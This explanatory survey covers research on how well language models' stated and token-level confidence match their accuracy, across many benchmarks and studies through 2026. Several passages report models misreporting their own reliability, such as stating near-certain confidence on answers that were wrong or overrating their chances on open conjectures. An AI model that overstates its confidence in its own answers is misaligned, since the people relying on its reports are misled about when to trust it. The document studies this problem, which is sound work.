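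Imitation is therefore a more convincing explanation for the round numbers than for the overconfidence. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five changes a percentage by at most 2.5 points, and many of the errors in the 2023 study were ten times as large.

### Prompts since 2025

Models that have trouble with a scale of 101 numbers might do better with a shorter one. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 reduced ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also made confidence slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Each step is five percentage points, so a model that already writes multiples of five loses almost nothing. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worst on the same measure.

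Other changes to the prompt have been less reliable. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models of seven or eight billion parameters on questions about medical images, and found that only variants of top-k consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence. Stated confidence changed by an average of 4 to 8 points, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. A system that sends answers below that threshold to a person would treat those answers differently because of the wording alone.

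*REHEARSE* (2025) gives a model practice without changing its parameters. The model plays a game in which it answers questions, states its confidence and sees its score under a proper scoring rule. A record of the game then goes into the prompt for later questions. The largest reported improvements are 0.727 in ECE and 0.133 in AUROC. These are best cases, but they fit the 2023 pattern of calibration being easier to improve than the ability to pick out errors.

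Several recent methods make the model consider rival answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model produce alternatives and rate its confidence in each one separately. Its hypothesis is that the total confidence in these incompatible answers is higher on questions the model gets wrong.

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* instead asks the model for all plausible answers in one reply, with probabilities that add up to 100%. On open-ended questions, the model must include "None of the above" because it can't list every possibility. The table compares this prompt with a plain request and with top-k using two guesses.

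| Model and questions | Plain: ECE / AUROC | Two guesses: ECE / AUROC | All candidates: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 / 0.658 | 0.393 / 0.655 | 0.202 / 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open questions | 0.630 / 0.645 | 0.570 / 0.640 | 0.331 / 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 / 0.648 | 0.178 / 0.734 | 0.136 / 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 0.277 / 0.679 | 0.186 / 0.705 | 0.100 / 0.718 |

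Asking for a probability for every candidate answer gave the best ECE and AUROC in all four rows, and accuracy hardly changed. Much of the improvement came from requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards brought the ECE down to 0.109, but on open questions it reduced AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674, so rescaling does not fully replace having the model weigh the answers against each other.

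The method did badly on olympiad mathematics. Compared with the plain prompt, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67%, raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305, and lowered its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. The researchers think this happened because a long derivation usually leads to a single answer, so the model has no natural list of alternatives to divide its confidence among.

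## Why studies disagree on which kind of confidence is better

Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chat models' stated percentages were usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues reported that token confidence was generally more accurate than stated confidence, and that its lead was larger on less common questions (*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, 2024).

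Newer studies still disagree. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token confidence for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found token confidence consistently better calibrated in preliminary tests, so it focused on that measure.

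These studies used the same names for different measurements. Tian's team estimated the model's probabilities from ten samples and asked it to state its confidence as a percentage, while Ni's team read the token probabilities directly and asked for a single word.

### "Certain" or "uncertain"

Ni and colleagues told four chat models to answer in a few words and add "certain" or "uncertain". The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5, which the paper calls GPT-Instruct and ChatGPT. Most of the questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. To get less common questions, the researchers reversed facts about celebrities. Instead of asking who a celebrity's mother is, for example, they named the mother and asked for a child of hers.

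Token confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. To turn it into a verdict of "certain" or "uncertain", the researchers used a fifth of the questions to find the cut-off that gave the most correct verdicts, then tested it on the rest. A verdict was correct if it was "certain" and the answer was right, or "uncertain" and the answer was wrong.

The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy. It shows how often a model would be correct if it gave the same verdict every time, using the verdict that is right more often for that set of questions.

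| Model and questions | Accuracy | Correct verdicts, stated | Correct verdicts, token | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 30% | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 30% | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-Instruct, Natural Questions | 40% | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 42% | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-Instruct, parents | 55% | 64% | 68% | 55% |
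| ChatGPT, parents | 58% | 62% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-Instruct, children | 15% | 72% | 86% | 85% |
| ChatGPT, children | 13% | 68% | 88% | 87% |

For both GPT models, token confidence beats stated confidence by more on the questions about children than on those about parents. But on the questions about children, token confidence is only about one point better than answering "uncertain" every time. The models were nearly always wrong on these questions, and the cut-off for token confidence was tuned on questions of the same kind, while stated confidence had no such tuning.

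Correlations with correctness don't need a cut-off, and they show a different pattern. On the questions about children, ChatGPT's rank correlation was 0.42 for token confidence and 0.37 for stated confidence, while GPT-Instruct's was 0.41 for token confidence and 0.44 for stated confidence. On the more common questions about parents, token confidence had a much higher correlation than stated confidence, at 0.58 against 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.44 against 0.26 for GPT-Instruct. The study therefore supports using token confidence to pick out right answers, but not the claim that its advantage grows on less common questions.

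Ni's team also compared the two measures with each other and found rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 across individual answers. When the team sorted the answers into ten groups by token confidence and compared group averages, the correlation was at least 0.75 in six of the eight cases. Averaging hides the differences between individual answers, which matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

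*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a larger study of 30 open models on eight classification tasks. When stated and token confidence were each averaged for every combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between these averages was 0.48. Across individual questions, the correlation was only 0.135 on average.

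### One answer, three contexts

A model's token confidence in an answer depends on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested whether this dependence could determine which measure of confidence looks better. They tested five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), for 20 settings in total. They gave the models no answer options.

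They first used Tian's prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label. Then they placed the same answer after three different texts and calculated the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answered "Canberra". The three contexts would be as follows.

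| Context | Text of the request | Text that opens the reply, before "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: | None |
| Label moved | Question: What is the capital of Australia? | Answer: |
| Confidence prompt | Instructions to give only a short best guess and its probability, then the question | Guess: |

The model produced its answer under the confidence prompt, so the token probabilities in the other two contexts are for an answer it might not have given there.

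| Average over 20 settings | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, label moved | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence, confidence prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

For each of 20 settings, Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of token confidence from the ECE of stated confidence. With the bare question, the average size of this gap was 0.304. Switching to the confidence prompt changed it by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. In 8 settings, the switch changed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE.

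The average ECE of token confidence barely changed because increases in some settings cancelled decreases in others. When the confidence prompt replaced the bare question, average token confidence rose from 15% to 73%. It had been below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, and it was now above accuracy in all 20. The higher confidence usually lowered ECE where the model got more than half the questions right, but never where it got fewer than half right.

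Rescaling alone can't explain the change in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on which answer has the higher confidence in each pair of a right and a wrong answer. If a right answer has a token confidence of 10% and a wrong one has 20%, doubling both or applying any other increasing function leaves the wrong answer with the higher confidence. AUROC can rise from 0.568 to 0.757 only if many pairs change order. Token AUROC rose in all 20 settings. Stated confidence looks better at separating right answers from wrong ones with the bare question, but token confidence looks better with the confidence prompt. The better measure clearly changed in 8 settings here too, and in 5 more the change was within the margin of error.

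Larger models, including one with 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as big. The effect was weaker in base models, where token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings.

### Why the instruction matters

Kim and Kang added the parts of the confidence prompt one at a time. Moving the word "Answer:" made little difference. Telling the model to give only a short guess raised token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, and also asking for a probability brought no further improvement.

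A likely reason is that a chat model given a bare question often answers in a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". "Canberra" is then an unlikely first word even when the model is sure of the answer, so its token probability partly reflects the model's phrasing. Telling the model to write only the answer removes much of that effect. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since even the simpler prompt asked for a single letter, and switching prompts changed the ECE gap by less than 0.06 for four of the five models.

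The researchers collected one set of answers with the confidence prompt and another with only the instruction to give a short guess. The two sets had nearly the same token confidence when measured with the bare question, but when measured with the confidence prompt, the answers that came from that prompt scored 19 points higher on average. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the models always picked the most likely next token, which depends on the prompt.

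That advantage doesn't explain the whole shift. For the second set of answers, token AUROC was 0.573 with the bare question, 0.730 with the confidence prompt and 0.775 with the prompt that had produced the answers, compared with 0.708 for stated confidence.

Differences in measurement may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of chat training on token calibration, and both could be right about what they measured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the ECE of token confidence rose from 0.04 in the base version of Qwen3-4B to 0.24 in the chat version. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that chat training improved token calibration across the Qwen3 family. The first team read the probability of a single letter on MMLU. The second averaged over the tokens of a whole response on the harder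 MMLU-Pro, with a prompt that also asked for brief reasoning and a confidence score.

Later messages in a conversation can also change the comparison. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that a single follow-up from the user lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence and raised the ECE of its token confidence, while P(True) hardly changed.

### Rating an answer someone else supplies

Stated confidence has its own weaknesses. To examine them, Kim and Kang wrote the answer themselves after "Guess:" and let the model add only the probability, without telling it where the answer came from.

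On average, the models gave the correct reference answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave it less confidence in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%. Counting ties as half, they favored the correct answer about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. This figure isn't directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers, because these were mostly hard questions, each of which at least one other model had got wrong. But it suggests that much of the information in stated confidence is about the question rather than the particular answer. The models could still reject an obviously unsuitable answer, since their average confidence fell to 18% when the researchers supplied the answer to a different question.

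The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than whether a plausible answer was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form got 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative. When the researchers used that alternative as the correct answer, plausible wrong answers got 1.9 points more confidence than correct ones.

On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. Sanz-Guerrero's team had found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own, but here nothing showed where an answer came from. The model may have believed its answer, which would also explain why it gave it. Its confidence could then be an honest report of that belief, but it would be little help in catching the error.

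### Missing and unstable percentages

A model may also fail to state a usable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five wordings of each question and then asking for confidence in a separate message. Their main confidence results cover five chat models.

On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence.

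| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On the four easier question sets, neither measure was consistently better calibrated. A study that used only MMLU-Pro would strongly favour token confidence, while one that used only the easier sets might find no difference.

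The averages leave out cases where fewer than 80% of the replies contained a usable confidence number. With one wording of the question, Mistral 7B gave a usable number in 0.2% of its replies on a set of film-review sentences and 42% on MMLU-Pro. With another wording, it did so in 99% and 95%. The request for confidence was identical in both cases, so the difference came from the wording of the question.

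Researchers differ in how they handle replies that don't give a confidence number. Karmakar and Chatterjee drop these replies and report how many there were. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* counts a reply without a valid answer and confidence as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. That is reasonable for a system that needs a number every time, but it makes stated confidence look worse than scoring only the usable replies would.

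Studies can also disagree because they ask for confidence in different formats. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing scored zero. Answering therefore has a positive expected score if the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 87% of their numerical replies, but they chose to pass in more than a quarter of those cases. No two formats had a rank correlation above 0.25.

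### What a fair comparison needs

Some conclusions hold despite these differences. Stated and token confidence are only weakly related across answers, so neither can replace the other. For short answers from small open chat models, token confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than stated confidence does, if researchers measure it under the prompt that produced the answer. Which measure is better calibrated depends on the prompt and on how hard the questions are.

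The next table shows how much some choices can change the results. The gap is again the difference between the scores of stated and token confidence.

| Choice to report | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt under which token confidence is read | Moves the gap by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC | Kim and Kang |
| Whether token confidence refers to the model's answer or the reference answer | Moves the ECE gap by 0.224 under the confidence prompt | Kim and Kang |
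| Rule for marking answers right | Moves the ECE gap by 0.181 with the bare question, 0.005 with the confidence prompt | Kim and Kang |
| Token probabilities averaged, or only the first one used | Moves the ECE gap by about 0.06 | Kim and Kang |
| Method of estimating ECE | Moves the gap by at most 0.027 | Kim and Kang |
| Token probability of an option taken as it is, or as a share of all valid options | Changes token ECE by 0.149 | Karmakar and Chatterjee |

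The last choice matters when a model is likely to start its answer with something other than an option letter. Suppose it gives "B" a probability of 6%, the other letters 2% in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 92%. Its token confidence in B is then 6% if all tokens are counted, or 75% if only the letters are. In the most extreme case, this choice changed the ECE from 0.891 to 0.066.

Published papers often leave such details out. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier studies, which used 15 methods to obtain a probability to compare with the model's stated confidence. Nine methods used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and six used one that did. For four of the 15, readers have to infer which kind of prompt it was.

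A fair comparison also needs a measure of ranking alongside ECE. Ghosh's team split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b),

where b is the overall accuracy. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and b, so it is high when confidence sorts answers into groups that are mostly right and groups that are mostly wrong. On 842 questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 and sampling agreement had 0.068. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had achieved its low ECE by staying close to the models' average accuracy.

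No prompt gives a neutral reading of token confidence, so Kim and Kang recommend choosing one that matches the intended use. A system that decides whether to show its own answer should read token confidence under the prompt that produced the answer. Any correction must be fitted under the same prompt. When they corrected token confidence from the bare question, a correction fitted under the confidence prompt gave a Brier score 0.124 worse than one fitted under the bare question.

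## Stated percentages on factual questions, from SimpleQA to the models of 2026

Results are easier to compare when researchers ask for confidence in the same way. Several tests since late 2024 have borrowed the wording of this request from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. One of the questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

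*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. Hired trainers wrote questions with a single answer that won't change over time. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two answers matched. After a third trainer checked a sample of 1,000 questions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty. Wrong reference answers can therefore explain only a little of any overconfidence.

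To measure calibration, the researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, so the percentages carried some information, but accuracy stayed well below the stated figure for all four models. The larger model in each pair was better calibrated.

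The larger models also knew more of the answers. On the standard test, which doesn't ask for confidence, o1-preview got 42.7% of the questions right and GPT-4o 38.2%, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4o mini and 8.1% for o1-mini. A model that is right 8% of the time has far more room to be overconfident. Wei and colleagues published their calibration results as curves without an overall score, so it is hard to separate the effect of accuracy on the difference in calibration from the effect of more careful percentages.

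*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated the measurement with questions in Chinese. All the models tested were overconfident when they stated more than 50% confidence. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, calibration improved with each increase in size.

### Asking the same question 100 times

Wei and colleagues also measured sampling agreement by asking each question 100 times and comparing how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. For all four models, more frequent answers were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, although its stated percentages were too high on the same questions.

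In 2023, Tian and colleagues found the reverse, that stated percentages were usually better calibrated than agreement among ten samples. The kind of question probably matters. A model's guesses about an obscure award vary between attempts, while the popular misconceptions behind many of the 2023 errors stay the same.

The counting method may also have made o1-preview look better calibrated than it was. The researchers grouped answers by matching their text, not their meaning, and about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" can count as different answers, which lowers the frequency of the most common answer. If o1-preview's answers were more consistent than they appeared in this count, it was somewhat overconfident by this measure too.

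### Questions chosen because models fail them

SimpleQA was designed to be hard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), most questions had to draw a wrong answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. According to the SimpleQA paper, trainers checked four responses from OpenAI models to each new question and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. For most of the work, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Later, one came from GPT-3.5.

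A filter of this kind can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% on each of 1,000 questions. It always gets 500 of them right, and it gets each of the other 500 right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated. The filter removes every question that the model gets right four times in a row, which includes all of the first 500 and about 13% (0.6⁴) of the others. On the roughly 435 questions that remain, the model still states 80% but is right only 60% of the time, so it appears overconfident by 20 points.

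The effect extends beyond the models that the trainers used as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of SimpleQA correctly and declined to answer 35%, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the questions are hard for models in general.

The filter explains at most part of the overconfidence. The repeated answers were to the same filtered questions, yet o1-preview's answer frequencies were roughly calibrated because its answers varied more on questions it was likely to get wrong. Its stated percentages did not fall enough on those questions. SimpleQA therefore shows that models don't lower their percentages enough on obscure facts, but it doesn't measure how overconfident they are on everyday questions.

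*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used an adapted version of the confidence prompt and found that newer models from several families still gave high confidence to wrong answers. When a model said that it didn't know, its stated confidence was nearly always close to zero, so the number added little information.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam uses a much stricter filter. The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety collected expert questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, and considered a question only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed, and the finished exam has 2,500 questions.

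The exam uses SimpleQA's method of asking for confidence. Its calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap across groups of answers, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE.

In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues compared four of OpenAI's reasoning models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* They also replaced each model's percentages with random numbers between 0 and 100, leaving the answers unchanged.

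| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error with random percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Random percentages would have been better calibrated than those of o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. The calibration error for o3 was by far the lowest, but not significantly lower than that of random percentages. That model spread its percentages almost evenly over the whole range, and its accuracy did not clearly rise with the percentages it stated.

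Han and colleagues then gave the models the much easier GSM8K problems. o3 was underconfident on these, answering 96.7% correctly but stating an average confidence of only 84%. When they also asked it to explain its confidence, the average rose to 90% and the calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, although o3 never gave the explanation. Its average confidence dropped from 84% on the easy questions to 55% on the exam, so it partly reflected which test was harder. But part of o3's improvement on the exam came from stating lower numbers in general.

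In August 2025, calibration errors on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranged from 34% to 89%. In late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the same exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second most accurate model had the lowest calibration error on the list, at 20%.

Higher accuracy reduces this error even if a model's stated percentages stay the same. A model that always states 100% has an error of 92% when it is right 8% of the time, and 45% when it is right 55% of the time. The next table compares each model's error with the error it would have if it always stated 100%. The figures for the named models come from the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which credits them to Scale AI as of February 2026.

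| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Second most accurate, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Most accurate, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the most accurate model of November were hardly better calibrated than a model that states 100% confidence every time. Most of their advantage over o1 comes from answering more questions correctly. The second most accurate model was clearly better calibrated than that, although stating 50% every time would have given it a calibration error of only about 4%.

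Faulty answer keys also inflate these figures. According to the wiki article, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organizers partially replicated the finding. If the estimate is right, a model that answered every one of those questions correctly with 100% confidence would appear about 30 points overconfident. The Center for AI Safety released a corrected version of the exam in September 2026.

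### ConfidenceBench

Results are more favourable when a test's questions aren't chosen for being hard for models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. One of the researchers wrote all the questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private to keep them out of training data.

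There are 50 questions of each of four types. Some ask the model to picture a physical scene, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Some need an exact calculation, and others ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The "unknowable" questions ask for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question has four options, so a model that is guessing should state 25% confidence.

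One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows the volunteer and eight of the models. The last column gives b(1 − b), the Brier score each would get by stating their overall accuracy, b, every time.

| Tested | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
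| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Two models had slightly better Brier scores than the volunteer, but their lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. The volunteer got fewer answers right but gave better percentages, which resulted in half the Brier score that giving the same percentage for every answer would have produced. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score depended more on accuracy. One volunteer can't represent people in general, so the comparison shows only that the best models score about as well as a careful person might.

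According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, five of the models did worse than random guessing. Their baseline is a guesser who is right 25% of the time and always states 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Lower scores are better, and this one is hard to beat because a guesser who is nearly always wrong, and knows it, has little uncertainty left. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than this baseline but better than it would have by always stating its own overall accuracy, so its percentages were useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse on both comparisons.

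The finding that newer models are not always better calibrated comes mainly from Flash-Lite, a small model that did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or at least 80%, and it was badly overconfident about physical scenes and words from books. Among the larger models, newer ones did better. The Brier score fell with each new version of Claude Opus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score was half that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

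The best models also erred toward underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On unknowable questions, the strong models tended to state 25% confidence, although they were right more often than that.

### The same models on portraits and documents

Two further tests in 2026 compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both new that July, and came to different conclusions about GPT-5.6-sol.

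In the August test, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits, one at a time, and asked whether each was a real photograph or an AI image and how confident the model was (*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*). Most of the 14 models tested in June were overconfident, with Llama 4 Maverick the highest at 29 points. None of the five July models was overconfident by more than 3.3 points.

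The July models' stated confidence also distinguished better between right and wrong answers. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and Fable 5's was 9.3 points higher. For most June models, the difference was within 2 points of zero.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested models as agents that search files with software tools before they answer. Each model attempted 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" condition, it also held many irrelevant ones. Sánchez also ran an easier quiz on reading charts.

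The table shows average stated confidence and accuracy over all answers that included a number. For the portraits, accuracy weights real and AI images equally.

| Task | GPT-5.6-sol: stated | GPT-5.6-sol: right | Fable 5: stated | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 92.9% | 92.8% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Documents, clean | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
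| Documents, buried | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on both the charts and the documents. That was accurate for the charts, but on the documents only about 82% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. Its good calibration on the charts is therefore weak evidence that it states lower confidence when it is wrong. In the clean condition, it stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, including the 21 that Sánchez's grading program marked wrong.

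Fable 5 was closer on the documents, with an average gap of about 2 points in the clean condition and 8 in the buried one. But when it stated between 80% and 89%, it was right only 65% of the time in both conditions, though there were just 46 such answers.

Some of GPT-5.6-sol's apparent errors may be grading mistakes. The program rejected some right answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". A more tolerant version changed 46 verdicts across all six models, about 3% of the total, from wrong to right. GPT-5.6-sol would be calibrated in the clean condition only if about 19 of its 21 answers marked wrong were right, which is unlikely. Sánchez reports that confident errors remained common under every scoring method, though their exact share varied.

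The portrait result is also less exact than a gap of 0.1 points suggests. Two thirds of the images were AI-made. If every image counts equally, GPT-5.6-sol was right on 90.9% and about 2 points overconfident, while Fable 5 was right on 92.4% and almost 10 points underconfident. The models also saw four labelled example portraits before they started, and GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell to 84.5% with one alternative set.

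### Models released since

By the autumn of 2026, overconfidence had shrunk to a few percentage points for the leading closed models on some tasks, and a few models had become underconfident. Overconfidence was still large when these models checked other texts for errors or judged their chances of solving research problems, and it was also large in at least one open-weight model.

The most direct evidence on recall comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). In November, the researchers asked models to name the person who wrote a text, without web access or a list of candidates, and to give their best answer even when unsure. Like SimpleQA, this tests what a model remembers. The table shows one of the paper's comparisons.

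| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | −9.5 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | +7.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | +6.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | +38 points |

The models of 2023 usually stated 80% or more, whatever the question. The four closed models here were mostly guessing, and their stated percentages reflected this, averaging less than 25%. The percentages from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, did not reflect its guessing. Fable 5.2's higher percentages were also informative, since it was right 87% of the time when it stated 25% or more.

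Models were less well calibrated when checking someone else's text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models whether a text contained a false or unsupported statement. GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 16 points and GPT-6 Luna by 18. The study's specialised judging models were less overconfident. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%.

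Prompts can still improve calibration. Hsiao reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8% on a set of fact-checking tasks by warning it about past overconfidence and asking it to reason before judging.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is almost no help in predicting whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify an answer written by a teenager. It was easier to tell from the stated percentage which model had given it than whether the answer was right. Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right, GPT-5.6 Sol's showed no clear relationship, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong.

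The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy among the leading models appeared in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and to state its chance of success on each. It resolved nine (10.3%), a considerable achievement, but its average stated chance was 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

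## How difficulty changes overconfidence

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about open conjectures, whereas the July models were hardly overconfident about portraits. Much of that difference comes from how hard the tasks were. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan, Bien and Moore looked for the same effect in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions. They registered their main analyses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the data, but they added the comparison of hard and easy sets only afterwards.

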